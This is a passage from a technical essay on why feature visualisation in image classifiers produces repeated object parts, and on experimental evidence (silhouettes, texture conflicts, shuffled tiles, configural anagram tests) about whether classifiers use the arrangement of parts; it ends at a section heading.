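The effect is easiest to derive for networks with global average pooling, such as GoogLeNet. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces a grid of activations for each of its features. Let $f_k(p)$ be the activation of feature $k$ at grid position $p$, and let $N$ be the number of positions. Global average pooling replaces each grid with its average, and the class score is a weighted sum of these averages:

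$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_p f_k(p) \right)$$

The weight $w_k^c$ sets how much feature $k$ counts towards class $c$. It is the same at every position, so the two sums can trade places:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{N} \sum_p M_c(p), \qquad M_c(p) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(p)$$

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) derived this form in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* and called $M_c$ the class activation map. They used a sum instead of an average, which changes only the scale. $M_c(p)$ is the evidence for the class at position $p$, and the class score is the average of that evidence over the image.

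Now take a small pattern, such as a patch of pepper skin, on a blank background. Because convolutional filters are the same everywhere, moving the patch by one grid step moves its responses by one step and leaves their sum unchanged, except near the edges. Let $\Delta$ be the total evidence that one copy adds. If the copies are far enough apart that no feature responds to two of them at once, $n$ copies give

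$$S_c = S_0 + \frac{n\Delta}{N}$$

where $S_0$ is the score of the blank image. The tenth copy adds as much as the first, whether or not the ten patches would fit together into a pepper.

Zhou and colleagues used these maps to locate objects in photographs, and the maps often highlighted parts of them. The strongest evidence for a hen or a briard (a breed of dog) was on the head, and for a barbell it was on the plates. If the evidence for an ostrich is also concentrated on its head, drawing more heads is an easy way to raise the average, which would help explain the ostrich heads without bodies.

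### What each copy costs

A penalty on the image could in principle stop the copies from accumulating, but the pixel norm and total variation are also sums over positions. A blank background contributes nothing to either, and a patch contributes the same amount wherever it is. If one copy has a penalty of $r$, then $n$ separate copies have a penalty of $nr$, and the search is maximising

$$S_0 + n\left(\frac{\Delta}{N} - r\right)$$

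If the bracket is positive, each added copy raises the total until the frame is full, whereas if it is negative, the total is highest with no copies. So no value of $r$ makes one copy better than both none and many.

A larger canvas doesn't reduce repetition. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) divide both penalties by the area of the image, so on a larger canvas the penalty for one copy shrinks in the same proportion as the copy's contribution to an averaged score. Each copy is as worthwhile as before, and the canvas has room for more.

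The search can also vary the contrast of each copy. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that, in networks without normalisation layers, a wider range of pixel values produces correspondingly larger activations. A copy drawn at a fraction $s$ of full contrast would then add $s\Delta/N$ to the score, while a squared pixel norm would add only $s^2 r$ to the penalty. The copy raises the total for any $s$ below $\Delta/(Nr)$, and the best contrast is half that value. However large $r$ is, a faint enough copy still raises the total, so a stronger penalty of this kind makes all the copies fainter without removing any. Total variation has the same effect at Mahendran and Vedaldi's usual setting of $\beta = 2$. At $\beta = 1$ it grows in proportion to the contrast, so the best result is again either no copies or a full frame.

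Patches that touch are a partial exception. When two patches of skin merge, the border between them disappears, which lowers the total variation. This favours a continuous sheet of skin over separate patches, but it doesn't particularly favour a pepper.

In preliminary runs for their 2016 paper on facets, Nguyen and colleagues found that very heavy smoothing often left a single blurry object in the centre, which seems to contradict the argument. Heavy smoothing wipes out small patterns, and a pattern large enough to survive may fill most of the frame, which may explain why only one object appears.

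*SALVE* (2025) still uses these penalties. It synthesises images for features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents another network's activations using a few active features at a time. Its objective includes both the squared pixel norm and total variation, so the same arithmetic applies.

### A whole-pepper detector on a 7 by 7 grid

Even a network that has learned whole peppers can have this problem, as the following example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the last convolutional layer has a 7 by 7 grid, as in GoogLeNet, and all the weights are 1.

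A patch of skin fills one cell and provides 10 units of evidence, so it adds 10/49 to the class score. A whole pepper fills 3 by 3 cells. Six of these cells show skin and provide 60 units in total. The other three show the stalk and parts of the outline, which provide no evidence by themselves. A separate unit responds only to whole peppers and adds a bonus $B$ for each one. Blank cells provide no evidence.

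| Image | Total evidence | Score if $B = 20$ | Score if $B = 40$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin in all 49 cells | 490 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| One pepper, blank elsewhere | $60 + B$ | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| One pepper, skin elsewhere | $460 + B$ | 9.8 | 10.2 |
| Four peppers, skin in the other 13 cells | $370 + 4B$ | 9.2 | 10.8 |

A pepper takes up nine cells, which would contribute 90 units if they all contained skin. Replacing that skin with a pepper raises the score only if $60 + B$ is more than 90, so $B$ must be more than 30. With a bonus of 20, the best image is a frame full of skin, even though the network has a unit that detects whole peppers and contributes twice as much as a patch of skin.

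With a bonus of 40, the best image contains four peppers, the most that fit without overlapping, and skin fills the gaps. A stronger detector makes the search repeat whole peppers instead of patches, but no value of $B$ makes a single pepper the best image, because the network adds the same bonus for each additional pepper.

Adding a penalty to the example cleans up the background more than it reduces the number of peppers. If each filled cell has a penalty of $q$, in the same units as the evidence, loose patches of skin raise the score only while $q$ is below 10. With a bonus of 40, a whole pepper raises the score until $q$ reaches 11.1, so a penalty of 10.5 would leave four peppers on a clean background. With a bonus of 20, peppers stop raising the score at 8.9, before the skin does, and no value of $q$ makes them appear.

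### How the copies grow out of noise

These totals describe the best images, but the search also has to reach them. For an averaged score, the gradient is the average of the gradients at the separate positions:

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_p \frac{\partial M_c(p)}{\partial x}$$

By chance, random noise weakly resembles pepper skin in many places. Each place has its own term in the sum, with the same factor of $1/N$, so progress in one does not slow progress in another. The patches grow in parallel, and no step makes one of them the main object.

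The same sum explains the mixture of changes that Nguyen and colleagues described in 2016. Some of its terms strengthen an existing ostrich and others start a new one, but the search receives only their total.

Later in a run, the search can probably gain more by changing areas that are still empty than by strengthening existing copies. Once a copy reaches its best contrast, the penalty cancels any gain from strengthening it further. Mahendran and Vedaldi also set a hard limit on pixel values, which has a similar effect.

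The order in which patterns appear can also trap the search. In the network with a bonus of 40, suppose the frame has already filled with skin. To draw a pepper, the search must replace three cells of skin with a stalk and an outline. If the whole-pepper unit responds only to a finished pepper, the score falls from 10 to 9.4 before the bonus raises it to 10.2. Gradient ascent with small steps will not cross that dip, so the frame stays full of skin even though four peppers would score 10.8.

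The dip disappears if the unit also responds to unfinished peppers. If its response rises evenly as each of the three cells changes, each change adds 13.3 units and removes 10, so the search can build the pepper one cell at a time. Whether the search finds a whole object therefore depends partly on how the detector responds to incomplete ones.

### Class score or log-probability

With the class score as the objective, a further copy is as valuable when the class is far ahead of its rivals as when it is behind. This is not true of the logarithm of the class probability. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, compared the gradients of three possible objectives:

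| Objective | Gradient |
|---|---|
| Class score, $S_c$ | $\dfrac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$ |
| Probability, $P_c$ | $P_c \left( \dfrac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k P_k \dfrac{\partial S_k}{\partial x} \right)$ |
| Log-probability, $\log P_c$ | $\dfrac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k P_k \dfrac{\partial S_k}{\partial x}$ |

The sums run over all classes, including $c$. Taking class $c$ out of the sum in the last row gives

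$$\frac{\partial \log P_c}{\partial x} = (1 - P_c)\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} - \sum_{k \neq c} P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x}$$

The probabilities of the other classes add up to $1 - P_c$, so both terms shrink towards zero as $P_c$ approaches 1. The training signal shrinks in the same way on a photograph that the network already classifies with confidence.

The gradient of the plain probability has an extra factor of $P_c$, which makes it tiny at the start of a search as well. With 1,000 equally likely classes, it is a thousandth of the gradient of the log-probability. "Plug & Play Generative Networks" suggests that this small gradient, rather than the involvement of other classes, may be why earlier researchers got poor images from the plain probability.

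In the 7 by 7 example, suppose the other 999 classes always score zero. Each patch of skin adds 0.204 to the class score. The first patch also adds 0.204 to the log-probability, but the forty-ninth adds only 0.010. With a penalty of 0.05 per patch, a search on the class score would fill all 49 cells, while a search on the log-probability would stop at 39. The log-probability search would stop sooner in a network where each patch added more to the score. Using the log-probability therefore limits the number of copies, but the limit depends on how far the class score is ahead of the other classes' scores, not on how many peppers a photograph normally shows.

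The fading can stop the search from adding patches only if there is also a penalty, because without one an extra patch still raises the log-probability slightly. Some optimisers also offset the fading. Mahendran and Vedaldi's algorithm, for example, takes larger steps relative to the gradient when recent gradients have been small.

Optimising log-probability also changes which parts are worth copying. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues explain that an image optimised for the "hartebeest" score is likely to activate the "impala" unit strongly as well, because the two antelopes look alike. If impala is the only other class with a substantial probability, adding a body that raises both scores equally does not increase the log-probability of hartebeest, but adding a feature that only the hartebeest has does. This objective could therefore favour isolated distinguishing parts over a complete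 animal.

Results with the log-probability are mixed. The Plug & Play researchers recommend it because it fits their probabilistic account of the method, and they report that it works well. However, they mostly searched through a generator, a network trained to draw realistic images, so the good results may have come from the generator rather than the objective. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues tried an equivalent logarithmic form and found it no better than the plain probability, while the class score gave better-looking images than either. The class score is still used, for example in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025).

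### Where the arithmetic is only approximate

CaffeNet, which produced the bell pepper image, has fully connected layers instead of global average pooling. The first of these layers has a separate weight for every feature at every position, so a patch of pepper skin could raise the score a lot in the centre and not at all in a corner. Training on photographs with peppers in different places should reduce such differences, but it doesn't guarantee equal weights. The later layers can also respond to combinations of positions.

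Zhou and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that position-specific weights are not essential. They replaced AlexNet's fully connected layers with extra convolutional layers and global average pooling. The modified network left the correct class out of its top five predictions for 20.9% of images, compared with 19.5% for the original. A network that averages its score across positions can therefore classify images nearly as accurately, although CaffeNet may work differently.

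Nguyen and colleagues also observed in 2016 that images for units in fully connected layers tend to contain several objects, while those for convolutional units often contain a single centred one. This would be expected if repetition comes from combining evidence across positions, since a convolutional unit responds to only one region. But that region is often smaller than the whole image, so the difference could also arise because there is less room for a second object.

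Max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in a region, weakens the effect of extra copies. AlexNet and VGG-16 use it over small windows between layers, where it can merge two neighbouring copies but leaves distant ones separate. If a network applies max pooling to the whole grid just before the class score, a second identical copy does not raise the score. *Viraliency* (2017), a paper on predicting which images will spread online, describes an intermediate option that averages only the largest few values in each grid. Extra copies then raise the score until they account for all the values being averaged.

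Zhou and colleagues trained GoogLeNet with global average pooling and with global max pooling. The two versions classified photographs about equally well, with top-5 errors of 13.2% and 13.9%, so a network can recognise objects well whether or not extra copies of a part raise the score. The gap was somewhat wider when the networks also had to draw a box around the object, with top-5 errors of 43.0% for average pooling and 45.3% for max pooling.

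The researchers' explanation is that average pooling rewards the network during training for finding all the discriminative parts of an object, while max pooling requires only the most discriminative one. If so, average pooling encourages the network to learn more of the object, but also encourages repeated parts in synthesised images. Running the same search on both versions of GoogLeNet would be a good test of the additive account, although any difference could also reflect the different features they learned.

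Wide receptive fields are a further complication because several copies of a part may fall within the same field, where one copy can change the response to another. A feature in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 can depend on a region 196 pixels across, which is most of the 224-pixel input. Brendel and Bethge note that drawing on so much of the image also makes it unclear which pixels produced the evidence at each position in Zhou and colleagues' maps.

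BagNets avoid this because their receptive fields are small, so the additive formula is exact for them when the copies are far enough apart. For ordinary networks, the best evidence is Brendel and Bethge's masking experiment, in which VGG-16 was close to additive over longer distances and deeper networks were less so. They measured the correlation between the effect of masking patches together and the sum of the separate effects. A high correlation doesn't show that the two are equal, since it would stay high even if the joint effect were always half the sum. The experiment also tested removing patches from photographs, and adding a tenth ostrich head to a crowded image might work differently.

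Vision transformers depart further from the formula. They divide the image into patches and combine information from them through attention, which is a weighted average. The weights add up to 1, so extra copies share a fixed total. Suppose there are 196 patches, and each patch of pepper skin gets 100 times the weight of a patch without it. One patch of skin then receives 34% of the total weight, four receive 68% and sixteen receive 90%. More copies still help, but each adds less than the one before. A real transformer repeats this over many layers and also encodes the position of each patch, so the example is only a rough guide.

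### What repetition implies about learning

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* reports that MobileNet, a compact convolutional network, tends to produce clusters of repeated motifs, such as several ladybirds or butterflies. The paper interprets this as strong reliance on local features. But if the ladybirds are complete, they resemble the outcome with a bonus of 40, in which the network has a strong detector for the whole object and the search repeats the object. We can't tell from the number of insects which explanation is correct.

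Whether each repeated object is complete is more informative, mainly when the objects are intact. Several intact peppers suggest that the network responds to whole peppers, provided that their form didn't come from the image prior or the starting image. An image filled with loose skin is harder to interpret. The network might not respond to whole peppers at all, as would be true of a BagNet with very small patches. It might respond to them too weakly for a whole pepper to raise the score as much as loose skin in the same space. Or it might respond to them strongly, but the search failed to find an image that contains one.

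The objective alone can also produce repetition. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues distinguish between maximising a feature at one position and maximising it at all positions at once. The network and filter are the same in both cases, but only the second objective directly rewards extra copies. Most of the article's images use the second objective, so their repeated patterns may partly reflect that choice.

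If the search keeps adding lighthouses, the network has probably not learned to lower the "beacon" score much for extra ones, at least in the images that the search passes through. A network could learn to do so, for example through a unit that responds to pairs of lighthouses and has a negative weight for "beacon". As with the extra fox ears, training does little to encourage this, and a network could still have learned the shape of a lighthouse without learning to penalise extra ones.

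Testing whether the network responds to shape requires changing the arrangement of the parts while keeping the parts the same. In the 7 by 7 example with a bonus of 20, a whole pepper on a blank background scores 1.6, and the same nine pieces scattered over the frame score 1.2. The network is therefore sensitive to arrangement, even though its highest-scoring synthesised image contains only skin.

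## Whether image classifiers use the arrangement of parts

Researchers can test whether a network uses the arrangement of parts by showing it altered pictures of objects and recording the labels it outputs. The test doesn't use gradient ascent, so the search process can't distort the result. The test is difficult because changing one property of a picture nearly always changes others.

### Silhouettes, outlines and glass figurines

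An early result seemed to show that image classifiers use whole shapes. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, argued that networks become sensitive to shape when they learn to classify photographs. Their networks correctly named 80–90% of a set of coloured drawings, and about 40% when the drawings were reduced to black silhouettes. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, thought 40% was too high for a network with no information about shape, but well below human accuracy.

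They ran five experiments on AlexNet and VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG-16. In the first, they filled 40 silhouettes with the surface of another object, such as a teapot covered in golf-ball dimples. VGG-19's first choice matched the shape for five images, the texture for four and neither for the other 31. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the same group, describes this as classification by texture, but VGG-19 gave the texture's label a higher probability than the shape's for only 23 of the 40 images. The shape's label was more probable for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only three of the 20 animals.

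The next two experiments used 20 photographs of glass figurines and 40 outline drawings. Neither network's first choice was right for any image, and VGG-19 had the right answer in its top five for only two images in each set. Both networks did better on black silhouettes: VGG-19 had the right answer in its top five for 20 of 40 images, and AlexNet for 15. But when the researchers recoloured the same silhouettes, the number of correct answers fell to nine for red figures and seven for white figures on black. The shapes had not changed, so the networks must have been relying partly on colour.

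All these pictures look unlike the photographs in ImageNet, so a failure to classify them is hard to interpret, but the wrong answers are more informative. VGG-19 labelled a bear silhouette drawn with straight edges "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", which are all objects with straight edges but without the overall shape of a bear. Baker and colleagues therefore proposed that networks use short stretches of contour but not how those stretches fit together.

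To test whether image classifiers use the arrangement of parts, researchers rearranged the parts of six silhouettes that VGG-19 could already classify correctly, leaving most of the local contour intact. VGG-19 still had the right label in its top five for five of the six. Ten students who saw each picture for one second named 97% of the intact silhouettes but only 23% of the scrambled ones. In a companion experiment, the researchers kept the overall form and changed the local contour. People had no difficulty with these pictures, but the networks could no longer classify them correctly.

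Baker and colleagues concluded that the networks have no access to global shape. Six pictures are too few to support that conclusion, and on average VGG-19 gave the right label 2.26 times as much probability for intact silhouettes as for scrambled ones. Either the network made some use of the arrangement of parts, or the scrambling damaged some of the local contour.

Doshi and colleagues describe a later test by Baker and Elder (2022), who cut silhouettes in half horizontally, flipped the bottom half and rejoined the pieces. This changes the overall form but preserves the contour of each half. Baker and Elder concluded that deep networks do not capture the configural side of human shape perception. Doshi and colleagues point out that the flip leaves a symmetrical shape unchanged, and that a black-and-white silhouette can hide subtle differences in configuration.

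### Shape against texture

Geirhos and colleagues made natural-looking pictures in which shape and texture conflict. They used style transfer, an extension of the texture method described earlier, which changes an image until its texture sums match one picture and its deeper activations match another. One of the resulting images has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet-50 gave it a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant, 26.4% of being an indri (a kind of lemur) and 9.6% of being a black swan, leaving almost nothing for any kind of cat.

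The usual measure in such a test is shape bias, the share of answers that match the shape among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. Doshi and colleagues put it at about 95% for people, whereas a standard ResNet-50 typically chooses the texture on 70–80% of trials.

However, shape bias measures a preference, and a network may prefer texture without being bad at recognising shape. Suppose one network classifies 30 of 100 pictures by their shape, 10 by their texture and the rest as something else. Its shape bias is 75%. A second network classifies 60 by shape and 40 by texture, so its shape bias is 60%, although it recognised twice as many shapes. The first network's higher score could be due to its being poor at recognising texture.

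The test also doesn't isolate the arrangement of parts. A network that recognises a cat by one pointed ear gives the shape answer, but it may not encode where the ear belongs.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise three further objections in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. Style transfer carries over colour and pieces of contour along with the texture, so the "texture" answer may depend on local shape. In the human experiment, participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Style transfer also covers both the object and the background with the conflicting texture, and a network that computes its class score by adding up evidence over positions will count all of it.

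Doshi and colleagues have evidence for this last point. When they ran 86 models on a version of the test with the texture removed from the background, shape bias rose consistently and substantially. For ordinary networks, the gain was about as large as that from training on stylised images.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, instead of putting cues in conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories, mostly the ones that a ResNet-50 classified with the greatest confidence. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a 3 × 3 or 6 × 6 grid and shuffling the tiles. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test and saw each picture for a fifth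 of a second.

The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
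| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT, trained on images and text | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The ResNet-50 with basic training lost much more accuracy from the 6 × 6 shuffle than from the smoothing filter. Burgert and colleagues infer that such networks rely mainly on local shape, not texture. But by their own measures, the shuffle left about 18% of the edge structure, while the filter, at almost the same setting, left about 52% of the texture. A filter that removed as much texture as the shuffle removed shape might have lowered accuracy much further.

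A network that ignored arrangement completely could show a drop similar to the one from 83.2% to 27.6%, so the drop alone does not show that arrangement matters a great deal. BagNet-33 ignores arrangement and uses windows 33 pixels wide. In the 3 × 3 grid, where tiles are about 75 pixels wide, about 44% of the possible windows fall inside a single tile. In the 6 × 6 grid, where tiles are 37 pixels wide, only about 3% do, and the rest cross a cut. The finer shuffle therefore destroys most of the local features as well as the arrangement.

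The 3 × 3 shuffle is more relevant here because it mainly disrupts the arrangement of large pieces. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83.2% of its accuracy, so it often didn't need that arrangement. But people kept 96.5% of theirs, and they can perceive the arrangement of parts. A good score on shuffled pictures therefore shows only that the pieces were enough to identify the object, not that the classifier can't perceive how they are arranged.

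Burgert and colleagues' correction is therefore weaker evidence against the local-parts view than their title suggests. If an AlexNet-style network responds to the contour of an ostrich's head rather than to the texture of its feathers, it still responds to a part. The modern ResNet-50 is a stronger challenge to that view, because it has the same architecture as the basic ResNet-50 but performed much better on the altered images. Burgert and colleagues caution that its training may have included alterations like those in the test.

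### Two animals from the same sixteen patches

A cleaner test would use two different objects that contain exactly the same parts. Doshi and colleagues made such pairs with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a text description. For a wolf and an elephant, the method works as follows:

1. Start from one noisy image and choose a rule for rearranging the 16 squares of a 4 × 4 grid.
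2. Ask the generator what noise to remove so that the image looks more like a wolf.
3. Rearrange the squares by the rule, and ask what noise to remove so that the new arrangement looks more like an elephant.
4. Put the second answer back into the original order, combine it with the first and remove the resulting noise.
5. Repeat until the image is clear, then run a second stage that raises the resolution from 64 to 256 pixels across.

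The finished squares show a wolf when arranged in one order and an elephant in the other. Every prompt asks for a painting with "simple black paint texture" on a grey background, so texture and colour are little help in telling the animals apart. The set covers nine animals: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf.

The Configural Shape Score (CSS) is the share of pairs in which a model names both animals correctly. With $N$ pairs, and with $x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$ as the two images in pair $i$,

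$$\text{CSS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[ f(x_i^{(1)}) = y_i^{(1)} \text{ and } f(x_i^{(2)}) = y_i^{(2)} \right]$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's answer, $y$ is the correct name, and the bracket counts as 1 when both answers are right and 0 otherwise.

Both answers have to be right because a model that looked only at the squares would give the same answer to both images. It could name the wolf in every pair that contains one and reach 50% accuracy on single images, but its CSS would be zero. A model that guessed at random among nine names would get both images right in 1.2% of pairs (1 in 81).

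The squares in the two arrangements do not match perfectly after cropping. Doshi and colleagues crop each image from 256 to 224 pixels, which removes 16 pixels from every side, so a square in a corner loses nearly half its area while one in the middle loses nothing. The joins between squares also differ between the arrangements, and a model might recognise an animal from a distinctive join.

BagNets can test for both problems because they can use joins and cropped edges but not the overall layout. They scored between 1.4% and 5.6%, although their top-1 accuracy on ImageNet photographs ranges from 41% to 61%. Local differences therefore help little, at least within regions of up to 33 pixels.

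### The scores and their margin of error

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models. Their main set contains 72 pairs, which is the number of ways to choose a first and a second animal from nine, and the published percentages correspond to whole numbers of pairs. If the pairs are a random sample of possible anagrams, the standard error of a score $s$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{72}}$$

| Model | Training | Pairs correct, of 72 | CSS | Standard error, in points |
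|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with text | 56 | 77.8% | 4.9 |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Images with text | 56 | 77.8% | 4.9 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 44 | 61.1% | 5.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled images | 17 | 23.6% | 5.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled images | 12 | 16.7% | 4.4 |
| BagNet-33 | Labelled images | 4 | 5.6% | 2.7 |
| BagNet-9 | Labelled images | 2 | 2.8% | 1.9 |
| BagNet-17 | Labelled images | 1 | 1.4% | 1.4 |

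The two ViT-B/16 models have similar designs and accuracy on ImageNet (76.35% for the one trained on labels and 74.96% for SigLIP), but SigLIP named both animals in 39 more pairs. Sampling error can't explain that 54-point gap, though it could easily explain the seven-point gap between the label-trained ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50.

ResNet-50 scored well above random guessing, which would get about one pair in 72 right, and its lead over BagNet-33 is a little more than two standard errors. ResNet-50 probably uses some structure wider than 33 pixels, though not very effectively.

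Doshi and colleagues later made a set of 1,440 pairs and tested all 86 models again. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.99, and the ranking of the models held. With that many pairs, the standard error is at most 1.3 points. However, the larger set uses the same kind of generated image, so it doesn't correct any flaw that all the pairs share.

The best models came close to the human level, which Doshi and colleagues measured in a small laboratory experiment. Participants saw each image for three quarters of a second, then a burst of visual noise, and picked their answer from nine icons. Seeing a picture of each possible answer may help people find its shape, which is the objection Burgert and colleagues raised against the earlier human test. Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that the human level is only an approximate benchmark.

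### Where the arrangement enters the computation

In a vision transformer, patches exchange information only through attention, so Doshi and colleagues could block exchanges over particular distances. DINOv2-B/14 divides the image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches. In one condition, each patch could attend only to patches within one or two steps of it, and in the other only to patches farther away. The class token, an extra vector that gathers information from the patches for the final answer, could always attend to everything.

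The researchers applied these masks to one layer at a time. Restricting the middle layers to nearby patches changed the class token substantially and lowered the CSS, but restricting them to distant patches had little or no effect. Masking the early or late layers had less effect. They infer that early layers describe each patch locally, middle layers reinterpret it in light of distant patches, and late layers collect the results.

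The two masks differ in size as well as distance. Only 13 positions lie within two steps of a patch, counting the patch itself, so the first mask blocks about 95% of the grid and the second about 5%. Part of the damage could come from the amount of information lost rather than its distance. A fairer control would allow each patch 13 positions chosen at random from the whole grid. The restriction to nearby patches disrupted the labelled ViT-B/16's class token less than DINOv2's, which suggests that the dependence on distant patches is partly specific to DINOv2 and not just a result of blocking most of the grid.

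Convolutional networks have no attention mechanism to mask, so Doshi and colleagues compared activations instead. They used 60 image pairs of each of three types: the same squares arranged as different animals, different squares showing different animals, and different squares showing the same animal. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the two images' activations, which is 1 when the activation vectors point in the same direction.

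In the early layers of EVA-CLIP G/14, images made from the same squares were the most alike. A little past the midpoint, images of the same animal began to grow more alike, and in the last layers having the same squares made no difference. This change did not occur in ResNet-50, where even in the last layers a wolf and an elephant made from the same squares resembled each other more than two wolves did.

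This is probably the most direct evidence for the local-parts view of ResNet-50, because the class scores are weighted sums of the activations in its final feature layer. It is not conclusive, because cosine similarity combines all directions in the activations, while the "wolf" score depends on only one of them, as with fc7 in AlexNet.

Across all the models, those with a higher CSS tended to be less influenced by shared squares in the last layer (a correlation of −0.70) and more influenced by the animal's category (0.80). *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) adds that high-scoring models preserve the spatial relations between patches into their deeper layers, while distant context adds detail to the description of what each patch contains.

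The way a transformer encodes position also affects its configural sensitivity. A standard ViT-B/16 adds a learned code for each place in the grid. Rotary encoding makes the attention between two patches depend on the distance and direction between them. Among ViT-B/16 models trained on labels, the CSS was 23.6% with the standard encoding, 38.9% with another relative encoding and 51.4% with rotary encoding. If these models had otherwise similar training, labels alone can produce a good deal of configural sensitivity in a suitable architecture.

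Doshi and colleagues consider the training objective more important. DINOv2 is trained to make its description of a small crop match a second network's description of a larger view of the same picture, which rewards it for relating parts to wholes. Training on captions may have a similar effect, since a caption describes the whole scene. This explanation is plausible, but the models also differ in data and size, so the comparison can't show that the objective is the cause.

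### Shape bias can rise without configural sensitivity

Three methods are known to increase shape bias. Training on stylised images makes texture useless as a cue. Adversarial training exposes a network to small input changes designed to mislead it, and also changes how synthesised images look. The third method keeps only the strongest activations in each layer. Doshi and colleagues found that all three clearly raised shape bias but changed CSS little or not at all.

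They also mapped which image regions drove the decisions of a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images, and found that these were often still small, texture-rich fragments. Stylised training evidently reduces the use of some local cues without making the network combine the others into a whole. The earlier result that a ResNet-50 can learn to classify stylised photographs well is therefore weaker evidence of whole-object recognition than it first appears.

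Shape bias and CSS still have a correlation of 0.64 across the 86 models, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. CSS predicts several other abilities better than shape bias does. Its correlation with accuracy on noisy images is 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias, and its correlation with reliance on the foreground object rather than the background is 0.76, compared with 0.32.

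### Whether unfamiliar style explains the failures

An anagram looks like a dark painting on grey, and a network trained on ImageNet photographs was trained on few such pictures. SigLIP and EVA-CLIP were trained on large image-text datasets, which probably contain many more paintings. The ranking could therefore partly reflect how many images in this style each model was trained on.

Doshi and colleagues respond that even models with a low CSS can classify single anagram images correctly, so the style does not make the images unrecognisable to them. The strength of this response depends on how often the models succeed. If a model classifies each image correctly with probability $p$, regardless of its result on the other image in the pair, its CSS will be $p^2$. ResNet-50 would therefore score 16.7% if it classified 41% of single images correctly, and general difficulty with the style would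 be enough to explain its score. If it classified 50% or more correctly, the same CSS would be lower than expected. It would be getting one image in a pair right and the other wrong more often than expected, as models do when they rely on the squares. Comparing each model's CSS with $p^2$ would separate the two explanations better than CSS alone.

The stylised networks are stronger evidence against an explanation based on style. Their training images had the textures of paintings, so a painted surface should affect them less, but their CSS hardly improved. The gain from rotary encoding also fits poorly with this explanation, unless those models also had more varied training images.

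Differences in how the models classified images could also affect their scores. For most models, Doshi and colleagues took the highest score among the ImageNet classes that belong to each animal. Lizards have 11 such classes and elephants three, which may bias uncertain answers towards "lizard". SigLIP instead compared each image with text prompts for the categories. But EVA-CLIP and DINOv2 used ImageNet classes and still scored 77.8% and 61.1%, so the classification method is unlikely to explain the main difference.

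### Which networks fit the local-parts view

The view fits BagNets by design, and it fits AlexNet and the VGG networks fairly well. AlexNet and the VGG networks, or close relatives of them, produced the scattered peppers and ostriches, and Baker and colleagues found that VGG-19 could usually still name a silhouette after its parts were rearranged. The evidence for AlexNet and the VGG networks is weaker than the number of experiments suggests, because the decisive experiment used six pictures.

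The view that classifiers use only local parts is a good approximation for a standard ResNet-50. The network names both animals in a sixth of the pairs, which it should not do if the view were exactly right, but its last layers still respond more to the squares than to the animal. The 2026 paper describes convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on labels as failing the test. That description is too broad for the transformers, whose scores ranged from 23.6% to more than 50% depending on how they encoded position.

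The view is wrong for DINOv2, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, at least for the nine animals in the test. Nobody has run the test on peppers or lighthouses, and Baker and colleagues' first experiment suggests that results for animals may not hold for manufactured objects.

Even a high CSS doesn't imply that feature visualisation would produce one whole animal. CSS records which label the classifier scores highest, but not by how much, and it doesn't compare images of one animal with images of several.

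## Fixes that reshape the search in image space

If every region of the image can produce its own copy of a part, an obvious remedy is to stop the search from working on all regions equally. Some fixes confine the search to the centre or settle large shapes before small ones. Others change how the search represents the image, mainly to suppress noise, and their effect on repetition is less clear. None of these fixes adds information about what a particular class looks like, unlike the photographic averages that Nguyen and colleagues used as starting images.

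### Enlarging the image in stages

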